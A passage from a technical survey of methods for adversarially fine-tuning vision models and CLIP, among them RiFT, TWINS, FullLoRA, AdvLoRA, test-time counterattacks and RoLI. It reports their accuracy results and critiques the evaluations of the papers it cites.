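1. For each layer, gradient ascent looks for the weight change that most increases the loss on adversarial examples. The change may be at most 10% of the size of the layer's weights.
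2. RiFT picks the layer with the smallest increase and fine-tunes only that layer, on clean images.
3. It interpolates between the old and new weights and keeps the point with the best clean accuracy, provided that robust accuracy has dropped by no more than 0.1 points. The chosen α is usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

The layers differed enormously. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst 10% change to one layer lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. In another layer it lowered it by 53.03 points, which is nearly all the robustness the network had. A single L2 distance over all the weights counts these two changes by their size alone. (The test measured robustness, so clean accuracy may depend on different layers.)

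| Layers fine-tuned on clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10 at 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| Layer most critical to robustness | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Layer least critical to robustness (RiFT) | 83.44% | 53.65% |

RiFT gained two points of clean accuracy without losing robustness, while the three alternatives lost about one point of robust accuracy. The comparison is probably biased towards RiFT, because the alternatives lost more than the 0.1-point rule allows and so cannot have followed it. Zhu and colleagues also used test accuracy to choose which weights to keep, which can inflate gains this small.

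RiFT recovered only a small part of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. A larger network, WideResNet34-10, reaches about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and 87.41% after adversarial training. RiFT raised the 87.41% to 87.89%.

### Averaging weights during training

A related technique keeps a running average θ′ of the weights while training proceeds:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

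The user receives the averaged weights, and averaging keeps these near their starting point only in a short run. If the average starts at the pretrained weights and τ is 0.999, the pretrained weights still make up 37% of it after 1,000 updates, but less than 0.005% after 10,000.

The main benefit of weight averaging in adversarial training has been robustness. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports sizeable gains on CIFAR-10, which lasted for about 25 epochs. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that the benefit is limited because the network overfits to its adversarial examples late in training, and the averaged weights gradually overfit too.

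Both studies trained networks from scratch. The closest evidence for CLIP comes from CARE, a method by Nguyen and colleagues. With training at 4/255, its averaged encoder had slightly higher zero-shot clean accuracy than either of the two encoders that were averaged.

### Batch normalization

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. For a signal h, the layer computes

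(h − μ) / σ,

where μ is the signal's mean and σ its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. The layer also keeps running averages of both, which it uses after training, when images may arrive one at a time.

These stored statistics are part of what the network learned in pretraining, although they are not weights. Suppose a signal had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in pretraining, and a batch from the new task gives the values 3 and 5. The batch has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalizing with the batch statistics turns the 5 into 1. Normalizing with the pretraining statistics turns it into 3. Switching from one set of statistics to the other therefore changes the next layer's input, even if no weight changes.

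### TWINS

*TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the stored normalization statistics to carry information from pretraining into fine-tuning. It starts from a ResNet50 adversarially pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tunes it on downstream tasks.

Liu and colleagues first tried two better-known remedies on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a set of photographs of everyday objects. One kept the network's features close to those of the pretrained model, and the other continued training on some of the pretraining data. Neither improved clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256, both raised clean accuracy slightly but reduced robustness. They suspect that the added terms were too strong and hindered learning. But they tried a wide range of strengths, down to 0.00001 for the feature term, so this can hardly be the whole explanation.

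TWINS (two-wing normalization) uses two networks that share all their weights outside the batch-normalization layers. The Frozen Net normalizes with the means and standard deviations stored in pretraining. The Adaptive Net normalizes with those of the current batch and updates its running averages. Each training step goes as follows:

1. PGD perturbs every image in the batch, attacking the Adaptive Net.
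2. The training program splits the batch in two. One half goes through the Adaptive Net and the other through the Frozen Net.
3. It adds the two losses and updates the shared weights.

With p_A and p_F for the two networks' predictions, the joint loss is

L = Σ (first half) CE( p_A(x′), y ) + λ · Σ (second half) CE( p_F(x′), y ).

Splitting the batch keeps the computation close to that of ordinary adversarial training, and only the Adaptive Net is used after training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy varied little for λ between 0.1 and 3 (90.5% to 91.6%), but at λ = 10 the network did no better than guessing.

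An optional warm-up before training updates the stored normalization statistics to suit the new task better, using one pass over perturbed images from the new dataset.

The table compares TWINS with plain adversarial training at 8/255. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at the same budget.

| Dataset | Plain, clean | TWINS, clean | TWINS with warm-up, clean | Plain, robust | TWINS, robust | TWINS with warm-up, robust |
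|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77% | 91.24% | 91.95% | 48.46% | 49.81% | 49.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48% | 70.72% | 72.12% | 23.47% | 26.73% | 25.72% |
| Caltech-256 | 75.90% | 76.86% | 77.35% | 43.85% | 43.69% | 43.92% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 65.74% | 68.09% | 67.64% | 22.82% | 22.33% | 23.58% |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.09% | 64.98% | 66.12% | 12.30% | 14.37% | 13.80% |

Without warm-up, TWINS raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.18 points and robust accuracy by 1.21. These figures come from the more robust of two runs for each method. Liu and colleagues also report averages over three runs, which show a clean gain of about 2.7 points and a robust gain of only about 0.5, with losses of about a point on Caltech-256 and CUB200. The clean gain is more dependable, and it also appeared, at 1.4 points, on a dataset of textures that look quite unlike ImageNet's photographs.

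### Better accuracy with more movement

TWINS preserves statistics from pretraining, but on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256 its weights moved away from their pretrained values faster than in plain adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was higher on all three datasets. The learning rate chosen for TWINS was three times that of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and the same on the other two.

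Liu and colleagues attribute the faster movement to normalization. When a layer normalizes with the current batch, doubling the weights that feed into it doesn't change its output, because the standard deviation doubles too. The gradient for those weights is then half as large. In the Frozen Net the standard deviation is fixed, so the gradient doesn't shrink in this way, and the measured gradients were larger but no more erratic. Liu and colleagues argue that this helps the network leave a poor starting point quickly and makes the end of training more stable. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 2.86 points between its peak and the end of training with plain adversarial training, and by 0.52 points with TWINS.

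To separate this effect from that of the pretraining statistics, they replaced the Frozen Net's stored means and standard deviations with 0 and 1. Clean and robust accuracy both dropped relative to full TWINS, so the pretraining statistics contribute. On some datasets the altered version still beat plain adversarial training on one of the two measures, which suggests that the larger gradients also help.

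Liu and colleagues developed the method for robustly pretrained models, which they consider indispensable for robustness on new tasks, and tested it only on ResNet50. The statistics it preserves come from adversarial training, so they carry over some robustness. Statistics from standard pretraining describe a network's activations on clean images, so they might help less when every training image is perturbed.

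Most vision transformers, including CLIP's, use layer normalization instead of batch normalization. Layer normalization computes the mean and standard deviation from each input's features and stores neither, so a Frozen Net would have no pretraining statistics to keep. Liu and colleagues propose extending TWINS to these models because, they argue, their reasoning about gradients still applies. That version would lack the stored statistics, which their own ablation found to matter.

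## Training only a small share of the parameters

Another way to keep the pretrained weights from changing is to freeze them and train a small number of added parameters. Supporters reason that freezing the weights preserves what the model learned in pretraining, so the added parameters should provide the robustness. Training also needs less memory, and each robust version of a model requires storing only a small set of added parameters alongside the shared pretrained weights.

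Freezing the pretrained weights guarantees only that the original model can be recovered by removing the added parts. While those parts are in use, every image passes through altered layers, so predictions on clean images can change as much as they would after full fine-tuning.

The counter-argument is that a small update cannot make an ordinary model robust. Keeping CLIP's embeddings almost constant under attack is a large change in its behaviour and may require coordinated changes in many layers.

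### Low-rank adaptation and its relatives

Most of this work uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix. If the matrix W has d rows and k columns, the layer's output for an input x becomes

h = Wx + BAx,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the engineer chooses. B usually starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with exactly the pretrained model. Afterwards the engineer can add BA to W, and the model runs as fast as before.

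ViT-B, a common vision transformer, has many 768 × 768 matrices, each with 589,824 weights. With r = 32, A and B together have 2 × 768 × 32 = 49,152 parameters, or 8.3% of the matrix's count. With r = 2, they have 3,072, or 0.5%. But BAx can change the output in at most r independent directions out of 768.

Adapters are small trainable modules that sit between the frozen layers. Bias-only tuning, or BitFit, changes only the constants that layers add to their outputs. Visual prompts change only the input.

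### FullLoRA

In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated why ordinary LoRA gives less robustness than full fine-tuning. They compared a ViT-B trained on clean CIFAR-10 images with one trained on perturbed images. The two models differed most visibly in layer normalization, which rescales the signals before each attention and feed-forward block. Ordinary LoRA leaves the scale and shift of layer normalization frozen, so its low-rank matrices receive signals scaled for a model trained on clean images.

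FullLoRA gives each low-rank branch a trainable layer normalization of its own:

h = Wx + BA · LN(x), with LN(x) = a · (x − μ) / σ + b

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the input's features, and a and b are trainable. FullLoRA also adds branches to the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, and to the classifier head. Ordinary LoRA adapts three attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices in each of the 12 blocks, a total of 4.72 million parameters at rank 32. FullLoRA trains 4.85 million, about 6% of the 85.15 million that full fine-tuning updates. The engineer can no longer merge the additions into W, because the normalization depends on the input, but the extra computation is small.

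Yuan and colleagues started all the models in the next table from standard ImageNet pretraining and fine-tuned them for 40 epochs on perturbed images alone. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255 both for fine-tuning and for measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Full, clean | LoRA, clean | FullLoRA, clean | Full, robust | LoRA, robust | FullLoRA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
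| CIFAR-10 | 82.83% | 84.11% | 87.16% | 48.26% | 45.13% | 46.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.02% | 63.91% | 61.23% | 27.49% | 22.53% | 25.80% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 93.40% | 94.00% | 93.48% | 67.60% | 60.00% | 64.02% |
| TinyImageNet | 44.79% | 45.12% | 45.25% | 22.07% | 18.42% | 20.80% |
| ImageNet | 73.82% | 73.84% | 73.98% | 47.39% | 42.32% | 45.17% |

FullLoRA closed more than half of the gap in robustness between LoRA and full fine-tuning on every dataset. It never closed it completely.

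The clean accuracies give little evidence that freezing parameters protects the model. FullLoRA's clean accuracy was 4.3 points higher than full fine-tuning's on CIFAR-10, but the two were within half a point of each other on the other four datasets. On TinyImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images reached 84.89%, and adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 40 points whether it updated 6% of the parameters or all of them. The gain on CIFAR-10 did not hold for the smaller ViT-S, where FullLoRA's clean accuracy was 78.97%, about a point below full fine-tuning.

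The added normalization accounts for only part of the improvement over LoRA. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, extending ordinary LoRA to the first layer and the head raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 1.1. Adding the normalization then raised them by another 1.6 and 0.7 points.

Training took 8.4 hours, compared with 11.2 for full fine-tuning. The saving in time is much smaller than the saving in parameters because PGD still has to compute gradients through the whole network, including its frozen layers.

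### The size of the update

If forgetting were the main danger, the smallest updates should keep the most clean accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show a different pattern:

| Trained part of ViT-B | Trainable parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization only | 0.04 million | 35.64% | 20.97% |
| First layer only | 0.04 million | 41.14% | 15.13% |
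| Aurora (a more compact relative of LoRA) | 0.09 million | 76.09% | 39.87% |
| FullLoRA, rank 8 | 1.27 million | 84.52% | 45.10% |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 4.85 million | 87.12% | 46.94% |
| FullLoRA, rank 64 | 9.62 million | 86.82% | 47.12% |
| All parameters | 85.15 million | 82.83% | 48.26% |

The smallest updates gave the lowest clean and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy peaked at rank 32, while robust accuracy was highest when every parameter could change. These results support the counter-argument when updates are very small, but suggest that an update of a few per cent can represent most of the changes a robust model needs.

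These downstream tests measure how well a small update fits a new task, and they are weak evidence about zero-shot ability. Wang and colleagues trained visual prompts and left every pretrained weight unchanged, but clean and robust zero-shot accuracy were both lower than after full fine-tuning.

### AdvLoRA and the starting point

Ordinary LoRA starts with a random A and a zero B. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*, argue that this is a poor starting point for adversarial training. Their method, AdvLoRA, takes its starting values from the pretrained weights:

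1. A clustering algorithm sorts the columns of each weight matrix W into r groups of similar columns.
2. The distances between columns and group centres become A, and the centres become B. (Ji and colleagues write the product as AB.)
3. Gradient descent adjusts both until their product is as close to W as it can get.
4. Adversarial training updates A, B and a number α that scales their product, while W stays frozen.

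The layer then computes XW + α · XAB for an input X. In their settings, α is 0.001, so the additions barely change the pretrained model.

Ji and colleagues applied this to BLIP, a vision-language model, for finding the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. They measured mean recall, which is the share of searches that return the right item in the top one, five or ten results, averaged over those three cutoffs. The attacks had a budget of 1/255.

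| Method | Trainable parameters | MSCOCO, attacked | Flickr30K, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 223 million | 73.65% | 76.02% |
| LoRA | 2.8 million | 57.71% | 76.82% |
| AdvLoRA | 2.8 million | 76.12% | 78.75% |

AdvLoRA did better than full fine-tuning on both collections of captioned photographs, with 1.3% of its trainable parameters. But LoRA's result on MSCOCO is suspiciously low. Its recall under attack was already 58.44% after ordinary fine-tuning, so adversarial training brought no improvement. Ji and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00001, which may have been too low for a method whose B matrix starts at zero. If so, a higher rate might have helped as much as a better starting point.

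The attack used only three PGD steps, but stronger tests gave similar results. With 20 steps, AdvLoRA's recall on MSCOCO fell only to 75.39%.

On clean images, AdvLoRA's mean recall was 79.92%, compared with 71.65% for full fine-tuning. LoRA (80.02%) and linear probing (80.86%) scored higher in Ji and colleagues' table, although they describe AdvLoRA as better than every alternative. The figure for full fine-tuning is also hard to believe, because it is lower than the same method's recall under attack on either dataset, and perturbing the images should not improve recall. The eight-point advantage over full fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that AdvLoRA preserves clean performance.

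### Learning from a few images per class

Training fewer parameters might be most useful when there is little training data, since it leaves the model less capacity to overfit. Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, trained rank-2 matrices in both of CLIP's encoders on 1, 4 or 16 images per class. Their published algorithm applies one perturbation to the whole batch, improves it by τ gradient steps, updates the matrices, and carries the perturbation over to the next batch.

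The table shows their results on ImageNet with the ViT-B/16 encoder. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 2, apparently on the 0–255 scale.

| Images per class | Ordinary LoRA, clean | τ = 1, clean | τ = 10, clean | Ordinary LoRA, robust | τ = 1, robust | τ = 10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.24% | 56.02% | 42.88% | 4.73% | 17.10% | 22.38% |
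| 4 | 71.52% | 67.81% | 65.93% | 5.12% | 37.74% | 45.07% |
| 16 | 73.41% | 72.03% | 67.00% | 5.51% | 30.24% | 57.56% |

With 16 images per class, the model's measured robustness rose a great deal, while its clean performance fell by 1.4 to 6.4 points. With one image per class, clean performance fell by 14 to 27 points, even though training changed only tiny matrices. The amount of data evidently matters more here than the number of trainable parameters.

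Ghiasvand and colleagues tested robustness with PGD and a single-step attack, so AutoAttack might give lower robust accuracies. They compared their models with ordinary LoRA and with prompt-based methods, but not with full adversarial fine-tuning. The clean accuracies are for the classes the models were trained on, so they don't measure how CLIP's accuracy changed on other tasks.

### Training only a head on top of the encoder

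Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, left the encoder alone and trained a small network on its output. They worked with models such as UniBind, which place images, video, audio and other inputs in one embedding space. If φ is the frozen encoder and g the new head, training has two stages:

1. On clean inputs, the head learns to reproduce the encoder's embedding by minimising ‖g(φ(x)) − φ(x)‖².
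2. On perturbed inputs, it learns to undo the attack. Liao and colleagues compared three losses: the distance to the clean embedding, cross-entropy with fixed class embeddings, and a contrastive loss that pulls clean and perturbed embeddings of the same class together.

The head has less than 1% of the model's parameters. Training it with the contrastive loss kept clean accuracy on ImageNet at 82.75%, compared with 82.9% for the original UniBind, but added little robustness. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.0% to 14.5% at 2/255 and from 0.3% to 5.25% at 8/255. Cross-entropy lowered clean accuracy to 63.8% and improved robustness even less, reaching 9.3% and 4.7%. The frozen encoder maps an attacked image to an embedding far from that of the clean image, and the head has to estimate the clean embedding from that output.

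Some results for other inputs look much better, probably because of a flaw in the test. On thermal images, which the model sorts into two classes, the cross-entropy head had a clean accuracy of 74.5%. Under attack, its accuracy rose with the size of the perturbation, from 93.0% at 2/255 to 98.6% at 8/255. This could happen if the attacks targeted the frozen encoder without the head. With two classes, an attack on the encoder pushes every image towards the wrong class, and a head that has learned this pattern can infer the correct class from the perturbation. An attack on the encoder and head together would not reveal the class in this way.

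### Which updates preserve robustness in ordinary fine-tuning

The largest comparison of small updates does not involve adversarial training. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (ICCV 2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B with standard pretraining on clean images, producing 231 models with seven methods. They tracked how robustness to 15-step PGD at 1/255 changed during training.

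On Caltech-256, clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model first uses what it learned in pretraining and later learns details of the new dataset that help on clean images but are easy to attack.

For each method, the study collected the best pairs of clean and robust accuracy from the whole run and computed the area under the trade-off curve they form. A larger area means a better compromise between the two.

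| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-only tuning (BitFit) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter (compressed adapters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapters | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

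Bias-only tuning was best on the two easier datasets and Compacter on the other three. Li and colleagues conclude that updating all parameters and updating only the head both give poor trade-offs on all datasets. Their results don't fully support this, since full fine-tuning beat LoRA and adapters on Caltech-256. The number of trainable parameters alone does not predict the result.

They also offer a toy model to explain why full fine-tuning should be more fragile, but it contains a mistake. A linear classifier adds up d weak features, each with weight 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of those weights. They calculate that 99% accuracy requires each feature to have an average signal of at least 2.33/√(k + d). Updating more weights would then let the classifier rely on weaker features, which are easier to attack. However, the calculation treats the k added terms as new, independent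 features, when they are existing features counted twice. When k = d, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which changes none of the classifier's decisions and so cannot change the signal it needs.

This ranking may not carry over to adversarial fine-tuning. Bias-only tuning did well in this study partly because it could keep the little robustness the model already had at 1/255. Adversarial fine-tuning has to create robustness at larger budgets, and the methods with the fewest trainable parameters failed to do that in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

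### AutoLoRa

Robustness on Caltech-256 rises and then falls, which suggests that training on clean images and training for robustness push the weights in different directions after the first few hundred steps. Methods such as TRADES train the same weights on both losses. For example, if the clean loss would change two weights by +2 and +1, and the adversarial loss would change them by −1 and +1, the combined change is +1 and +2. The first weight then increases, although the adversarial loss alone would decrease it.

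AutoLoRa uses low-rank matrices to keep the two objectives apart. The loss on clean images goes through the LoRA branch, and the loss on perturbed images goes through the main network:

- clean image: h = (W + BA)x
- perturbed image: h = Wx′

The method assumes that the two gradients conflict and make training unstable when both go through the main network. The curves from Li and colleagues agree with this only indirectly, because they come from ordinary fine-tuning and track accuracy rather than gradients.

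AutoLoRa has little in common with FullLoRA or AdvLoRA except its use of low-rank matrices. As Ji and colleagues point out, it updates all the model's parameters, so it neither freezes the pretrained weights nor reduces the size of the update. It also depends on robust pretraining. Yuan and colleagues credit AutoLoRa with improving robustness on downstream tasks, which is a different aim from preserving CLIP's zero-shot accuracy.

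Other researchers keep the small update but first train the classifier head adversarially, so that fine-tuning starts from a more robust model.

### Changing no weights at all

The smallest possible update is none. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, leave CLIP as it is and alter each image before classifying it. They noticed that attacked images are oddly stable: a little random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of clean images. Their method, test-time counterattacks (TTC), uses this as a warning sign:

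1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the incoming image and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length.
2. If it moves by 20% or more, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise.
3. Otherwise, run PGD to push the embedding as far as possible from where it was, again within 4/255.
4. Average the perturbations from all steps, with the most weight on the last, and classify the result.

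In symbols, the counterattack looks for

arg max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖,

where x is the image as it arrived, possibly already attacked. The search needs no label. It rests on the hope that an embedding in the wrong place will end up somewhere better if something pushes it away.

The table gives averages over 16 datasets with the ViT-B/32 encoder. Xing, Zhao and Sebe fine-tuned the TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE encoders on TinyImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Robust accuracy is measured under PGD-10 with the same budget.

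| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 61.51% | 2.70% |
| TeCoA | 40.25% | 26.54% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30% | 28.76% |
| FARE | 51.02% | 20.00% |
| TTC | 59.75% | 39.17% |
| FARE with TTC | 49.92% | 33.85% |

TTC lost only 1.8 points of clean accuracy on average, but that average includes a 10.65-point gain on EuroSAT's satellite images, and random noise alone produced the same gain. The average loss on the other 15 datasets was about 2.6 points, and the loss on ImageNet was 10.3 points. Against attacks of 4/255, TTC needed five counterattack steps instead of two. With five steps, clean accuracy was 55.99% and robust accuracy was 20.63%.

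Classification also becomes slower. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, measured 20.7 seconds per 1,000 images with TTC, compared with 3.6 for CLIP alone.

The comparison with fine-tuned models is unequal because the attacker in these tests knows CLIP's weights but not that the user will counterattack. Against TeCoA or FARE, the same attacker knows the entire defence, because it is in the weights. Later papers report better results, also assuming that the attacker does not know about the counterattack. *FPT-Noise* (2025) adjusts the strength of the counterattack to each image, and reports that this raised CLIP's average robust accuracy by 52.41 points at 1/255 and lowered clean accuracy by 1.12 points. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) guides the counterattack with several views of the image.

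Su and Balogh's own defence, ATAC, shows how misleading this kind of test can be. ATAC compares an image's embedding with those of flipped and rotated copies. If the differences all point the same way, it treats the image as attacked and shifts the embedding along their average. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 52.65% on clean images but 86.27% on images attacked at 4/255. The attack reveals the correct label, as it seems to have done with the thermal images, and Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits a flaw in untargeted attacks.

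An attacker who knows about such a defence can search for a perturbation that still works after the correction. Xing, Zhao and Sebe concede that these adaptive attacks can get around test-time defences. Su and Balogh report that ATAC keeps some robustness against them, and more than other test-time defences do.

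## Training the classifier head first and raising the perturbation gradually

Fine-tuning on a downstream task usually starts with a randomly initialized classifier head. If training also uses full-strength attacks from the first batch, the loss starts high, and large gradients pass through the untrained head into pretrained features that were already good. Some researchers think much of the damage to clean accuracy happens in these first few epochs. They propose training the head before the rest of the network, or starting with weak attacks and strengthening them over time.

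Khodabandeh and colleagues designed LORE's limit on embedding drift partly to prevent such early damage. The methods below instead change how training begins.

### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) developed the argument about the head for ordinary fine-tuning on clean images in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Fine-tuning changes a network's features more for inputs that resemble the training data than for other inputs. The head learns to fit the changed features, so it no longer suits the features of other inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

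They prove it for a network with two linear layers. A matrix B turns the input x into features, and the head v turns the features into a prediction:

f(x) = vᵀBx

For a training example with correct output y and squared error as the loss, the gradient for B is

2 (vᵀBx − y) · v xᵀ.

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and no update changes Bu. Updates to the head v aren't restricted in this way, because every input uses the same v.

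Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the correct output is their sum. The pretrained features are perfect, B = (1, 1), so the ideal head is v = 1. The new task's training data contains only the input (1, 0), with output 1, and the head starts at 0.

- **Linear probing** changes only v, which rises to 1. The unfamiliar input (0, 1) then also gets the correct output, 1.
- **Full fine-tuning** changes v and the first entry of B together, and stops once their product is 1. With very small steps, this happens at v = 0.786 and B = (1.272, 1). The training example is now correct, but the input (0, 1) gets 0.786.
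- **Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning** starts the second stage at v = 1. The training error is already zero, so nothing moves and both inputs stay correct.

The general theorem gives a lower bound on the squared error L for unfamiliar inputs:

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

The important quantity is φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|, which measures how poorly the initial head v₀ matches the ideal head v\*. In the example, φ² is 1 if the head starts at 0, and 0 if the head starts at 1. The number of features is k, w\* holds the true coefficients, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. θ describes the angle between the directions the features use and the directions missing from the training data, and σ measures how much the unfamiliar inputs vary in their least variable direction.

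The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid the problem. However, its formula subtracts ε, so the bound is informative only when the pretrained features are nearly perfect.

### Linear probing before fine-tuning

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on ten pairs of datasets in which the test images differ from the training images. In one pair, the model learned from sketches and had to classify photographs and paintings of the same things. The table gives average clean accuracies.

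| Method | Images like the training data | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the head first gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of image. The difference between full fine-tuning and linear probing was especially large for CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder trained on ImageNet. On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, full fine-tuning reached 27.8% and linear probing 45.7%. PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP also lost much of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A, so part of that loss may be unrelated to attacks.

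As the theorem predicts, stopping early did not solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the unfamiliar images, full fine-tuning improved only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

Their measurements of the features fit the theory less well. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar ones by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear model features outside the training directions do not move at all. With linear probing first, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009, so the benefit of probing first may come mostly from moving all the features less.

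Training the head first may protect the pretrained features less when the training images are adversarially perturbed. A well-trained head leaves little error on clean images, so the gradients that reach the features are small, but a non-robust encoder produces large errors on perturbed images even with a good head. A random head also cannot be the reason TeCoA loses clean accuracy in the zero-shot setting, because the class texts act as a well-aligned head from the start.

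### RoLI

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, applied the two-stage approach to adversarial fine-tuning. They start from a robust backbone, meaning a pretrained network without its head that has already had adversarial training on ImageNet. Their method is RoLI (robust linear initialization):

1. Freeze the backbone and train a new linear head on perturbed images from the new task.
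2. Starting from that head, fine-tune adversarially, updating either the whole network or a small set of parameters. Any added adapters or LoRA modules start at zero, so this stage begins with exactly the model from step 1.

Hua and colleagues compared RoLI with randomly initialized heads on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256, CUB200 and Stanford Dogs. The backbone was Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. Training used seven PGD steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the robust accuracies below were measured with ten steps at the same budget. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay, and kept the model from the epoch that did best on validation data.

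| Parameters trained in step 2 | Random head, clean | RoLI, clean | Random head, robust | RoLI, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.28% | 84.01% | 40.04% | 46.25% |
| Adapters | 77.94% | 80.00% | 42.43% | 43.34% |
| LoRA | 77.68% | 81.39% | 42.17% | 44.37% |
| Biases | 79.07% | 81.09% | 43.74% | 44.20% |

Averaged over the four rows, RoLI raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 points. (A caption in the paper swaps these two figures.) Full fine-tuning gained the most, as one would expect if a random head hurts accuracy by letting the features change. Its average robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.3% to 57.0%, with a budget of 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on the others.

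Two thirds of RoLI's clean accuracy gain for full fine-tuning came from Stanford Dogs, where it raised clean accuracy from 65.85% to 91.55% and robust accuracy from 24.79% to 45.57%. But adversarial linear probing alone reached 91.55% and 45.45% on that dataset, so step 2 added almost nothing. The backbone's features probably needed no adjustment because Stanford Dogs takes its photographs from ImageNet. On the other four datasets, RoLI improved full fine-tuning by an average of 3.2 points in clean accuracy and 2.6 in robust accuracy.

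RoLI sometimes reduced robustness when step 2 trained only a few parameters. On the bird photographs of CUB200, bias-only tuning had 25.70% robust accuracy with RoLI, compared with 29.88% with a random head. Adapters and LoRA were also less robust with RoLI.

The head does not need adversarial training to protect clean accuracy. On Caltech-256, full fine-tuning gave these results:

| Starting head | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
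|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.35% | 49.13% |
| Trained on clean images | 83.23% | 52.85% |
| Trained on perturbed images (RoLI) | 83.78% | 55.42% |

Training the head on clean images achieved about nine tenths of RoLI's gain in clean accuracy and three fifths of its gain in robust accuracy. It also takes much less compute, because the first stage needs no adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-10 it achieved a smaller share of the improvement, but even RoLI gained only about one point of clean accuracy there.

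### Why adversarial probing needs a robust backbone

Hua and colleagues trace RoLI's robustness to the pretrained features. When they fine-tuned the robust backbone on clean Caltech-256 images, linear probing kept at least 20 points more robust accuracy than any other method because it doesn't change the features. But it works well only if those features already suit the task. They also compared linear probing with full fine-tuning across 51 models on the five datasets. The better probing did relative to full fine-tuning on clean accuracy in ordinary training, the better it did on robust accuracy in adversarial training, with a correlation of 0.896.

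A non-robust backbone has no robustness to preserve, so adversarial linear probing reached less than 5% robust accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256. An attack can greatly change such a backbone's features, and a linear head cannot undo the change. Replacing the ImageNet backbone with CLIP did not help. Full fine-tuning did best from non-robust backbones because it could change the features themselves.

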